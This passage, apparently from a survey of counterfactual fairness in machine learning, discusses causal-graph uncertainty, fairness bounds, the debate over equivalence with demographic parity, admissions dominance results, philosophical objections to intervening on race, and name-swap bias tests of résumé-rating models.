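In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The curve had a similar shape in a 2014 survey of British health service staff, where the task was to predict health from three measures of satisfaction and race was the protected attribute. In both datasets, an ordinary model and one that left out race scored worse than the fair predictor at every correlation. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored those two models by how far their predictions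 were from the fair predictor's, not by how much a change of race would alter their predictions, so the scores are not directly comparable with the fair predictor's.

A further problem with the law school test is that most of the unfairness it measured must come from something other than correlated errors. Suppose ε₂ = kε₁ + η, where η is independent of ε₁ and neither depends on race. A regression of L on A and G then leaves η as its residual, and the residual for G is still ε₁. Neither residual changes with a student's race, so a predictor that uses only these residuals stays counterfactually fair, whatever the correlation. Possible sources of the unfairness include the penalty on large coefficients in the fitting procedure and equations of the wrong form. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that misspecification caused the initial rise and numerical instability caused the final one.

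Hidden factors matter if they also influence A, a case these experiments leave out. They also matter if the school treats the path through earlier grades as fair, because it must then estimate β, the direct effect of race on exam scores, and correlated errors bias that estimate.

### Uncertain causal graphs

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) vary the causal graph. An auditor supplies the data, a trained classifier and whatever is known about the graph, such as arrows that cannot exist. The program draws many samples from the data with replacement and runs a causal discovery algorithm on each. It keeps every graph that the algorithm cannot rule out, fits equations to each one, and uses those equations to generate counterfactuals.

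The main output is a switch rate, the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one in the other group, or the reverse. In a simulation with two features, X₁ and X₂, Valério and colleagues obtained these rates for one classifier when they moved people from group 0 to group 1:

| What the auditor assumes | Average switch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.0% | 0 to 67.8% |
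| X₁ and X₂ do not cause A | 59.5% | 50.3 to 71.2% |
| A does not directly cause X₁ | 0.3% | 0 to 4.8% |

The second and third assumptions lead to opposite verdicts, and both give a narrower interval than making no assumptions. An auditor who wrongly ruled out the arrow from A to X₁ would have confidently cleared an unfair classifier.

The intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. Valério and colleagues assume there are no hidden variables and give each person a single counterfactual under each graph, which fixes the cross-world dependence. They also pool all the graphs, which gives more weight to samples that leave many arrows undetermined. An interval that contains the values from 95 percent of these graphs does not have a 95 percent chance of containing the true value.

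Su and colleagues take the worst case instead of an average. Causal discovery often establishes that two variables are linked but not the direction of the arrow between them, so some features are only possible descendants of A. Su and colleagues extend the bounds of Wu and colleagues by taking the lowest and highest values over every possible set of descendants, which is much quicker than checking every graph. A profile with k possible descendants has at most 2ᵏ such sets. The bounds would not account for the discovery algorithm reversing an arrow, and Su and colleagues show that even one reversal, including of an arrow that does not touch A, can make the algorithm misclassify which features A affects.

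### Training for several causal models at once

Someone building a predictor can try to make it acceptable under several rival causal models, but requiring exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict. In the exam example, an applicant in group 0 who scored 75 would have scored 82.5 in group 1 if people keep their rank, and 95 if everyone gains 20 points. A predictor that is fair under both models must therefore make the same prediction for scores of 82.5 and 95 in group 1. Repeating the argument for other scores shows that if predictions vary continuously with the score, they must be the same for everyone.

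Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore allow a tolerance, ε. If f is the predictor and x' a person's counterfactual features under a given model, they require

|f(x, a) − f(x', a')| ≤ ε

for every person, every other group and every model on the list. If a model gives a range of counterfactuals for each person, the inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

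To train the predictor, Russell and colleagues generate counterfactual records from each causal model and minimize the prediction error plus a penalty. For each model, they calculate how far the difference between each person's prediction and counterfactual prediction exceeds ε, and average this excess over people. The penalty is the sum of these averages multiplied by a weight, λ. Suppose ε is 0.1 grade points and a student's prediction is 2.9. If her counterfactual prediction is 3.0 under one model and 3.2 under another, the first adds nothing to the penalty and the second adds 0.2, before averaging and weighting. Russell and colleagues try a range of weights and choose the smallest that keeps the differences within ε. In their experiments, they required this for only 95 percent of people.

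"When Worlds Collide" tests the method on the law school data, using the latent-knowledge and additive-noise models from the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness. As ε decreases, the error rises from near an unconstrained predictor's error toward that of a constant prediction. On COMPAS, the paper uses two causal models that differ in some of their arrows. Logistic regression and a neural network both clearly beat a constant prediction even at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.5 and ε of at least 0.13, logistic regression does as well as the network. However, δ = 0.5 is a loose standard, because it lets half of a person's plausible counterfactual predictions differ from the actual one by more than ε.

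Russell and colleagues considered averaging the fair predictors from different models instead. They rejected this because the average could be very unfair under one of the models, and because a regulator might want to limit the worst case.

The guarantee covers only the models on the list. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked where such a list would come from, since people who do not know the true model rarely have a set of complete alternatives. If every model on the list leaves out the same effect of race, adding more such models will not protect against that mistake.

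### What a wide interval means for a verdict

An interval that includes zero does not show that a predictor is fair. For profile 3 in the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the data are consistent with a disadvantage of almost 15 points, so an auditor should report the result as undecided. An auditor who counted undecided cases as fair would reward lenders for keeping poor records, because less informative data give wider intervals.

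How to handle an undecided case depends on how harmful each mistake would be. A court considering a claim of past discrimination might require the whole interval to lie beyond the tolerance. A regulator approving a new system might require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance, which puts the burden on the developer. The developer can then change the predictor until the interval fits, as the linear program does, but this loses some accuracy.

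Reporting which assumption would reduce the range to a single value also helps. In the lending example, the share of results that depend on group is exactly 20 percent if nobody would lose a loan by belonging to group 1. People who know the lender can debate that assumption more easily than they can debate a range of 20 to 100 percent.

### Errors in the graph and missing overlap

Two analyses of COMPAS data show how much an interval can depend on the graph. Rho and colleagues found that race had an effect of exactly zero. Valério and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict reoffending from defendants' age, sex, charge and criminal record, without using race. Of the white defendants whom one classifier predicted would not reoffend, 28.8 percent would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black. Both ends of the 95 percent interval were 28.8 percent.

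The two analyses examine different predictions, so their figures are not directly comparable. But if race affected none of a classifier's inputs, the switch rate would be zero. Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes and, in their graph, attribute the association between race and the risk score to those causes. Valério and colleagues rule out hidden causes and place race before a defendant's criminal record, so they treat any association between race and the record as an effect of race. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other explanation is right.

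Informative bounds also require overlap. If no group 1 applicants live in rich neighborhoods, the lender's past decisions don't constrain the chance that group 0 applicants from those neighborhoods would have been approved had they belonged to group 1. Without further assumptions, the bounds on that chance run from 0 to 100 percent.

Software may hide this gap by filling it in. In the sampler used by Rho and colleagues, the equations start as random functions and change only to match observed records. For a combination that never occurs, approval and refusal remain equally likely for each background value, so the sampled approval rates would tend to cluster around one half. The resulting 95 percent interval could be much narrower than the 0 to 100 percent the data allow. An auditor should therefore check overlap before computing bounds. Even with good overlap, the bounds describe only the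 kind of people who enter the records, and selection may have made the groups differ in ways the graph leaves out.

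## Comparison with demographic parity, and the effect on decisions

Rosenblatt and Witter (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are in effect the same. An auditor can check demographic parity by comparing the predictions two groups received, without a causal model or bounds. If parity guaranteed counterfactual fairness, nobody would need to know how a person's features in one group relate to the features they would have in another.

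### The claim of equivalence

Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the background variables U are independent of A. They consider this essential to counterfactual fairness, because otherwise a person's underlying merit would depend on race or sex.

Under that assumption, they prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. If the definition holds for each person in group a, the group gets the same distribution of predictions as it would have had if its members had been in group a'. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, the actual members of group a' also get this distribution of predictions.

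For the converse, they start with any predictor that satisfies parity and call its output U. They then define a new predictor that returns U, so everyone gets the same prediction as before. Parity makes U independent of A, and a prediction that uses only U stays the same when A changes, so they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

They also tested six methods on the law school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Two of the methods simply enforce demographic parity by adjusting an ordinary model's predictions. One keeps each student's distance from the group mean in standard deviations, and the other keeps each student's percentile within the group.

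| Method | RMSE | p-value for a difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | Below 0.001 |
| Without race and sex | 0.933 | Below 0.001 |
| Inferred knowledge (Level 2) | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.908 | Below 0.001 |
| Distance from group mean | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Percentile within group | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two simple methods beat all three levels on fairness, accuracy and speed. This isn't quite right about accuracy, since Level 3 had a lower error than either simple method. The large p-values are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test compares ranks and can miss other differences.

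At Level 3, the residuals would have the same distribution in every group if race and sex were unconfounded and only shifted everyone's scores by a fixed amount. The test rejected equal distributions for earlier grades (p = 0.013) and far more strongly for exam scores. A parity check can therefore expose a wrong causal model, but passing it doesn't establish that the model is right.

### Silva's reply

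Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest graph, where A is unconfounded and the predictor uses only U, but he denies that parity implies counterfactual fairness. He gives the example of a standardized exam score, which satisfies parity but is counterfactually fair only if people would keep their rank when A is changed.

He attributes the mistake to reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. U is supposed to represent something about a person that would stay the same if they belonged to the other group. Labeling a predictor's output U does not make it a cause of anyone's exam score, and the output may well change if the score does.

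Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate this objection by saying that they are given only a predictor and may build a causal model of their choice. Read this way, their claim can be defended when A is unconfounded, because for any predictor that satisfies parity, some causal model fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. But if A may affect all the features, there is another model that fits equally well and under which the predictor is unfair, unless the predictor treats everyone the same. In that model, the features a person would have in one group are unrelated to those they would have in the other. Being free to choose the favorable model doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know what would happen to actual applicants.

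Under strong causal assumptions, demographic parity can be sufficient for counterfactual fairness. If X = A + U and each person's U would stay the same if A changed, a linear predictor satisfies parity only if it depends on X − A, which is U. Silva calls this a far less interesting result because the equation for X already determines how the two groups' features relate.

An admissions example from Zhang and colleagues shows the practical difference. A university can equalize admission rates for men and women by choosing the women it admits only from those who faced fewer barriers. Women who faced more barriers then get no benefit. Equality of opportunity has the same weakness, because the university can favor qualified women who faced fewer barriers over other qualified women.

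Rosenblatt and Witter observed this freedom when they ranked 40 Black men from the law school data by predicted grade. The two simple methods necessarily kept the ordinary model's ranking, but the three levels produced very different ones. Rosenblatt and Witter criticize the levels for this and ask how two methods that are fair under the same definitions can disagree so much about individuals. One answer is that parity constrains only the distribution of predictions for each group, so it permits many rankings. Silva adds that we should expect unstable rankings because these data predict grades poorly.

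*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which appeared after the reply, still cites the two theorems as showing that the criteria are equivalent.

### When a fair predictor violates parity

Even the implication that Silva accepts fails in other graphs. In the earlier example about firing teachers, the protected attribute is whether a class starts the year at a low level, and neighborhood influences it. A rule that flags every teacher in a poor neighborhood is counterfactually fair, because changing the class's level would not change the school's neighborhood. But the rule flags 80 percent of teachers with low-starting classes and 20 percent of the others, so it violates demographic parity.

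Selection into the data has a similar effect. The school in the earlier example has records only of people who scored at least 60 on a test that gives members of group 1 ten extra points. A predictor that returns the true U is counterfactually fair, but its average in these records is 80 for group 0 and 75 for group 1, because people in group 1 could get in with a lower U. Enforcing demographic parity on these records would give people with the same U different predictions.

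Fawkes and colleagues prove the general version for data selected from a population in which A is unconfounded. If A is confounded among the people selected, some truly counterfactually fair predictors violate parity in the data. But a predictor that is fair according to a model that wrongly assumes no such confounding will still satisfy parity. They conclude that in many applications, fitting such a model achieves only parity.

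A violation of parity is evidence against counterfactual fairness only when the protected attribute A is unconfounded in the data and the predictor uses no other features associated with A. Even then, it is evidence about the total effect of A. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* points out that parity is subject to Simpson's paradox in the Berkeley data, meaning that the overall gap between men and women can vanish or reverse within departments.

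### Matching the measure to the source of bias

Another possibility is that the right substitute depends on how the data arose. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, link counterfactual fairness to parity and two other group measures:

- Equalized odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both values of y. It extends equality of opportunity to people whose outcome was bad.
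- Calibration requires P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = ŷ). Among people with the same prediction, the outcome must be equally common in each group.

Let W stand for the part of a person's features that A does not affect, and S for whether that person is in the dataset. In this setting, a counterfactually fair predictor depends only on W, so the causal graph linking W, A and Y determines which fairness measure it satisfies.

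| Source of bias | Example | Graph | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one | W → true outcome → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Disease and social status both affect who gets a lab test | W – Y → S ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | Finances and group both affect who applies to a bank | A → S ← W → Y | Calibration |

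In the measurement case, W and A both influence the recorded outcome but are unrelated to each other, so predictions from W have the same distribution in every group. Selection changes this because the dataset contains only people with a particular value of S, which creates an association between the causes of S.

In the lab test example, suppose 20 percent of each group has a disease. Everyone who is ill gets tested, along with half the healthy people in group 0 and a quarter of those in group 1. A third of the tested people in group 0 are then ill, compared with half in group 1. A predictor that flags 90 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people in each group satisfies equalized odds. But it violates demographic parity, because it flags about 37 percent of tested people in group 0 and 50 percent in group 1.

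Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing in the graph causes A and that, within each group, only W carries information about Y. This leaves out cases where A affects a feature, such as education, that then affects the outcome. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that causal effects do not cancel exactly.

The faithfulness assumption is a problem for the proposal to achieve counterfactual fairness with existing group fairness tools, because a tool may enforce parity precisely by making the effects of A cancel. The standardized exam score is built this way, and Silva compares constructing such predictors to creating an unfaithful distribution. Counterfactual fairness also doesn't always match calibration. A coin flip is counterfactually fair, but it is not calibrated if the outcome is more common in one group, so for the two to match, the predictor must also retain what W reveals about Y.

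To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult data. Half of the people had it, and it changed the recorded race of most of them to "Other". They then introduced each kind of bias in turn and trained a counterfactually fair predictor. The table shows the predictor's gap between groups on each measure.

| Bias introduced | Parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
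|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, only the matching measure is close to zero. An auditor who picked the wrong measure would have judged a fair predictor unfair. An auditor of real data has to know which bias is present, and if several are present at once, it is possible that none of the three measures matches.

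Their predictor runs an ordinary model once for each group and averages the results, without changing the person's other features. The predictor is fair only under their assumption about W. For the insurer in the red car example, it would turn the fair formula 3X − 6A into 3X − 3, and a driver with U = 1 would get a quote of 6 in group 1 and 0 in group 0.

Anthis and Veitch also dispute that fairness must reduce accuracy, because biased data may be the wrong basis for measuring accuracy. With measurement error, their fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77 percent versus 83 percent) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82 percent versus 80 percent). They prove that the most accurate fair predictor on biased data is also the most accurate predictor on unbiased data when the bias comes from selection on the features. The same holds for selection on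 the outcome if selection doesn't change the overall frequency of the outcome.

### Parity among people with the same ability

The 2026 paper *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* restores part of the link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. When the noise is redrawn, as described earlier, counterfactual fairness becomes demographic parity among students of the same ability.

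The redrawn noise does not depend on a student's actual record, so once her ability is known, her features in group a' have the same distribution as those of actual students in group a' with that ability. If ability were known, an auditor could therefore observe both distributions that the definition compares. There is no cross-world correlation to estimate, because the model assumes that a student's features in one group are independent of her features in the other, given her ability.

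In the usual version of the counterfactual, setting a student's group to its actual value returns her actual prediction. When the noise is redrawn, the two predictions generally match only in distribution, because chance factors such as how well she slept before the exam are drawn again even if her group stays the same. The paper's appendix presents this as deliberate, because it averages out chance events that the criterion is not meant to preserve.

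Much then depends on what the model treats as chance. Suppose the women in Zhang and colleagues' example are equally able. If the model treats the barriers they faced as noise, the university could still favor women who faced fewer barriers, as long as it admitted men and women of equal ability at equal rates. If the model instead treats those barriers as part of the background that each person keeps, the university would have to satisfy parity within each level of barriers.

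### Whether fair policies are worse for everyone

Most of this debate concerns predictions, but *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a college applies causal fairness criteria directly to its admissions decisions.

They imagine a group of decision-makers who all want more graduates and, to varying degrees, more students from an underrepresented group. For each decision-maker, the value of admitting an applicant with record x is

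P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the underrepresented group, otherwise 0),

where λ is zero or more and differs between decision-makers. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy with the same limit on places is better for every one of them.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that almost every population makes every counterfactually fair policy strongly dominated. The theorem also covers path-dependent fairness and two criteria based on what would happen to applicants if admitted. For counterfactual fairness, the main conditions are:

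- the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on the ranking within each group;
- each group contains some applicants worth admitting;
- applicants fall into at least two categories, each with members of every group;
- the value of a person's record in one group and its value in the other have a joint probability density.

An undominated policy must use a single cutoff for each group. The fairness condition in one category of applicants and the need to fill the available places generally fix those cutoffs. The same cutoffs must also satisfy the condition in another category, and they do so only by coincidence.

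With a single test score, the theorem's last condition rules out models with additive noise or rank preservation, because in those models a person's score in one group determines the score they would have in the other. The theorem therefore does not apply to the simplest models that researchers use to build fair predictors.

### The admissions simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the result with 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group (A = 1). Race affects educational opportunity E, which affects preparation M, and both affect the test score T:

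E = 1 − A + e₁

M = E + e₂

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7e₃

The errors are independent and standard normal. The chance that an admitted applicant graduates rises with M. The college sees only race and test score and has places for half the applicants.

The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that admits everyone with probability one half, whatever their score. Admitting the top half of each group by test score would produce more graduates than this lottery without reducing the number of underrepresented students. The college could then give a few more places to the underrepresented group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

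A second theorem explains the lottery. Suppose an applicant with any given score could have had any score if she had belonged to the other group. Fairness requires the applicant with the highest chance of admission to have an equally high average chance in the other group, so every record in that group must have the same maximum chance. Applying the condition again to everyone else shows that all applicants must have that chance. If the college also recorded age, which race did not affect, a fair policy could depend on age but still not on the test score.

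The simulated lottery depends on a single term in the equations, EM, which makes a change of race alter different applicants' scores by different amounts. Without EM, a change of race would raise every underrepresented applicant's score by exactly 8 points and lower every other applicant's score by exactly 8 points. A policy with cutoffs 8 points apart would then admit the top half of each group and be counterfactually fair. It would also be the best policy for a decision-maker with a suitable λ, so it would not be dominated.

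Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that a constant effect would avoid the lottery, but they expect the effects of race on test scores to vary widely. This expectation is reasonable and makes exact counterfactual fairness a fragile requirement, but it is a weaker objection to an approximate version. If people would nearly keep their rank, a policy based on rank would rarely treat someone differently because of their group, even though only a lottery would satisfy the exact criterion.

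Another limit is that "everyone" in the result means only decision-makers who judge a policy by adding up the value of the applicants it admits. It excludes anyone who thinks it is wrong for race to change the decision about a person, whatever the effect on the totals. Nilforoshan and colleagues favor choosing policies by their consequences and including any preference for diversity among the goals. They concede that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people value, both of which are difficult.

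### Predictions, decisions and the cost of failure

Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions bears on the dominance theorem, though he does not discuss the theorem itself. A prediction estimates how one applicant will do, while an admissions decision also depends on the other applicants because places are limited. He says that the original criterion was not meant for predictions that use information about several people at once, and admits that the 2017 paper's abstract used the two words interchangeably. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of student success and then apply a separate rule, such as a minimum intake from disadvantaged backgrounds.

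With one test score and rank preservation, the distinction between predictions and decisions answers the charge of dominance. A fair prediction can rise with the score within each group, so the college can rank applicants by it and choose any undominated policy by setting a cutoff for each group. But the distinction does not help when an applicant could have had any score in the other group. A fair prediction based on race and score must then be the same for everyone, so the college cannot use it to rank applicants.

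Another problem arises when the disadvantage continues after admission. In the earlier university example, the fair prediction is 1 too high for everyone in group 0, because discrimination will keep lowering their success. Silva describes a loan applicant whose business faces ethnic prejudice from local customers. A counterfactually fair prediction gives less weight to that prejudice, but the applicant still has to repay the loan. Silva asks whether the lender is doing such an applicant a favor.

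A lender that goes by the actual risk would refuse the loan, and an admissions officer might reject students to protect them from failing. Silva replies that this reasoning assumes the applicant must bear most of the consequences of failure. Governments or charities could cover part of a loan, tax incentives could encourage banks to take the risk, and universities could make it easier for struggling students to transfer to a program that suits them better. He also suggests using ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and fair predictions to rank the rest.

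He offers no evidence on how well these measures would work, and none of them is easy to arrange. Without them, a lender that adopts fair predictions may leave some borrowers with debts they cannot repay. The measures would also change the lender's calculation, because a default would cost both sides less.

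## What it means to change a person's race or sex

A modeler can change a person's group by replacing the value of A, but it is less clear what event in the world this represents. Suppose an applicant in group 0 scored 60 on an exam where members of group 1 have a ten-point advantage, and suppose six of those points come from better schools and four from better test preparation after leaving school. "If she had belonged to group 1" then has at least three readings:

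| When her group changes | What changes with it | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| At birth | Schooling and test preparation | 70 |
| After she leaves school | Test preparation | 64 |
| When she applies | Only the group on the form | 60 |

Whether a predictor is fair can depend on when the change happens. A predictor that repeats the score is fair only if the applicant's group changes when she applies, while one that subtracts ten points from everyone in group 1 is fair only if her group changes at birth. Kusner and colleagues' law school model fits a change at or near birth, because it lets race and sex affect grades earned before law school. But Definition 5 takes the causal model as given and does not specify when the change happens.

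### Attributes that nobody can manipulate

The oldest objection comes from the statistician Paul Holland, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation." He argued in 1986 that a cause must be something the same unit could have been exposed to or not, as a patient could have taken a drug or gone without it. An attribute fails this test because, as he wrote in a passage quoted in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019), it can change only if the unit becomes a different unit.

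*Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) argues that race is relevant to causal studies mainly because it shows how the effects of other causes differ between groups. Holland's example is a set of tests constructed to alter the score distributions of Black and white test takers. On this view, the design of the test is the cause, and race helps to describe whom it affects and by how much.

Kohler-Hausmann separates the objection into two parts: nobody can assign a race to an adult, and almost everything else about a person comes after birth, so it may already reflect their race. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to see how people in New York treat a white man. The makeup changes his appearance, but a white Eddie Murphy of the same age would have had a different life, perhaps with a different education, manner of speaking and sense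 of humor.

The second part is a weaker objection to counterfactual fairness than to studies that try to isolate "race alone," because Definition 5 lets education and speech change along with race. But the model treats the counterfactual person as the same individual because the background variables U stay the same. If living as a Black man shaped every aspect of Murphy, as this objection holds, there may be little left for U to represent.

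It is fairly easy to imagine the same parents having a child of the other sex, but harder to imagine them having a child of another race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, notes that on nearly every account, membership in a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent. To give a person another race at birth, one must therefore give them different ancestors or suppose that society classified the same ancestors differently. Changing the ancestors casts doubt on whether it is still the same person, and changing how society classified them alters much more than one person.

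Kusner and colleagues reply that an idealized intervention on race is shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For a law school applicant, these might include moving her to another school, changing how her teachers treated her and changing the name on her application. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because people can claim that unfairness is real only if causal chains from race to an outcome are plausible. They cite a 2014 commentary by Glymour and Glymour, *Race and Sex Are Causes*, in support.

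Silva is blunter and describes as a "zombie" the argument that because race has many aspects, and no single intervention obviously controls them all, no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. He also quotes a jibe that many of the statisticians who say such things have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race or sex affects anyone's SAT score. The Educational Testing Service did publish Holland's 2003 report, but its interest in the conclusion doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

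Silva's logic is sound, since a school's funding can affect a student's grades whether or not anyone can define an intervention on her race. But this reasoning supports only claims about aspects of race, while Definition 5 changes A as a whole. The shorthand of changing A has a definite meaning only if the modeler can say which specific interventions it stands for. For the applicant above, a modeler who lists both schooling and test preparation gets a score of 70, while one who lists only test preparation gets 64.

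The philosopher James Woodward takes a position between the two sides in *Race as a Cause* (Woodward, 2026). He treats the impossibility of manipulating a property as a sign that causal claims about it are often unclear. He would replace "race causes lower income" with claims about the specific mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage, and he argues that causal analysis is central to studying them. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* is more cautious and recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because race often fails to meet the conditions for inferring causation.

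Woodward's advice would make the counterfactual clearer, but it would also change the criterion. A law school could ask what an applicant would have scored at a better-funded school, and use data on school funding to help answer the question. A predictor built to ignore the effect of funding would protect applicants of any race who attended underfunded schools, but it would not address effects of race that did not pass through funding.

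### Race as a social fact

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulation misses the main problem, which is that the counterfactual model would misdescribe race even if somebody could change a person's racial markers. She starts from social constructivism, the view that racial categories come from historical practices such as slavery, colonization and segregation rather than from biological differences. In her view, a constructivist cannot treat race as a separate trait attached to otherwise identical people, because the category consists partly of social relations and meanings.

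Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of an employer who says he dismissed a pregnant woman because she needed physical accommodations at work, not because she was pregnant. Needing accommodations is part of what pregnancy involves, so changing only "pregnancy" while holding that need fixed would leave out part of what pregnancy is. Recognizing the dismissal as discrimination requires knowing what pregnancy consists of and having a view about what is fair to pregnant workers. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept," one that both describes and judges an action, so no causal estimate can detect it without a moral theory.

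A causal graph with an arrow from race to neighborhood treats the two as separate things, which they may not be. Leavitt discusses an example from Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann in which a prosecutor reads the file of someone arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A Black man is an "expected" arrestee there, while a white man is "unexpected." The neighborhood's meaning therefore changes with the man's race, even when the neighborhood itself is held fixed.

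Leavitt accepts much of this account of race but denies that it rules out counterfactuals. An unexpected white arrestee is still white. Since membership in a race depends on descent, it can stay the same while the neighborhood changes, or change while the neighborhood stays the same. Comparisons that hold the neighborhood fixed and comparisons that let it vary are both well defined, although people may disagree about which one should be called the effect of race.

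Leavitt's reply is enough to keep the counterfactual meaningful, but it leaves Kohler-Hausmann's moral point standing.

Definition 5 is also less vulnerable to the objection than it first appears. It changes one applicant's race while leaving the society's racial order in place, so a modeler doesn't have to imagine race without segregation. But the modeler still has to decide which consequences of that order count as unfair, and cannot determine this from data.

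### Which possible world to compare

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) raises a further problem about what these counterfactuals mean. Its example is Nora, whose mortgage application an algorithm rejects, and the claim that she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina. On the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's account, the claim is true if she gets the loan in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. But similarity is vague. Nora could have the same income and address in such a world, or her family history could follow the usual pattern for her new group, and each of these worlds would resemble ours in a different way.

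According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, Pearl's answer is that people use a shared mental model of how the world works to judge which worlds are similar. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different standpoints and form different causal models. They also argue that counterfactual fairness may have to treat race as a biological attribute, because skeptics deny that races exist and constructivists define race in terms of social hierarchy.

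Their account of the 2017 definition is partly wrong. They write that it assumes a person's other features stay the same, but that assumption belongs to a flip test, not to Definition 5. A structural causal model also specifies the world to compare, which has the same U and the same equations but a different A. The vagueness therefore lies in the choice of model, where two modelers can disagree about whether Nora's family income would have changed. The argument about biology is weaker still, because a model can represent race as a social classification with social effects.

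Their practical advice still holds despite these criticisms. They ask designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they keep fixed and why. A designer who answered would at least have to say whether Nora's group changes at birth or when she applies.

### Moving the change to the decision-maker

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) treat the decision-maker's perception of a trait as the cause. A loan officer reading a file could have taken the applicant to be either white or Black, so the analyst doesn't need to imagine the applicant having lived a different life. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner explains that the natural moment to imagine the perception changing is when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Everything already in the file comes before that moment, so the analyst can hold it fixed.

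Critics doubt that perceptions of race can be separated cleanly from other perceptions. Kohler-Hausmann points out that the method assumes both that "Black" and "white" mean the same thing to every decision-maker and that it doesn't matter how the perception arose. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't share one perception of race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceiving someone's race and perceiving other relevant features are often parts of the same act, so trying to separate their effects is misguided.

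Even if these criticisms fail, Greiner and Rubin's proposal does not give a clear meaning to Definition 5. If the change happens when the loan officer opens the file, the applicant's exam score stays at 60. The proposal does give a clear meaning to a flip test, which concerns how a decision-maker treats the file, but it leaves out how group membership shaped the file's contents.

### Résumé studies and name swaps

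Résumé studies apply this idea in the labor market. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the responses. One well-known study used names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Because researchers assign the names at random, a systematic difference in responses must come from the name. Kusner and colleagues interpret such experiments as interventions on perceived race, which is one aspect of race.

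Kohler-Hausmann agrees that these studies can produce evidence of discrimination, but she has a different explanation for why they persuade people: most of us already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2020), this approach is limited because a "direct effect" of race covers only what remains after setting aside racial differences in housing, education and health.

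Holding everything else equal can also produce unusual applicants. Leavitt describes a French study that varied an applicant's apparent religion but kept the applicant's Senegalese origin fixed. Fewer employers would have responded positively to the apparently Muslim applicant. But the public debate in France mostly concerns Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither group in its comparison. When other features differ greatly between groups, changing only the group in a person's record may even produce a combination of features that no one in the data has.

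The same design works for language models. A tester asks a model to rate a résumé, then changes only the name, or a word such as "Muslim," and asks again. One advantage over testing employers is that the tester can run a fixed model on both versions from the same starting point, whereas an employer who reads the second version has already seen the first. If the model's output is partly random, the tester can run each version repeatedly to get a distribution of outputs.

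But such a test can reach the opposite verdict from counterfactual fairness. Take the exam with the ten-point advantage and let the change happen at birth:

| Rating rule | Change when only the name is swapped | Change if the person's group had been different from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the exam score | 0 | 10 points |
| Subtract 10 from the score if the name signals group 1 | 10 points | 0 |

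The ratings from the rule that passes the name swap include the whole effect of group membership, while the rule that fails removes that effect, as the fair insurer did with red cars. Both tests are valid. An employer who wants to know whether a model reacts to names needs the swap, but it won't detect advantages already recorded in the résumé.

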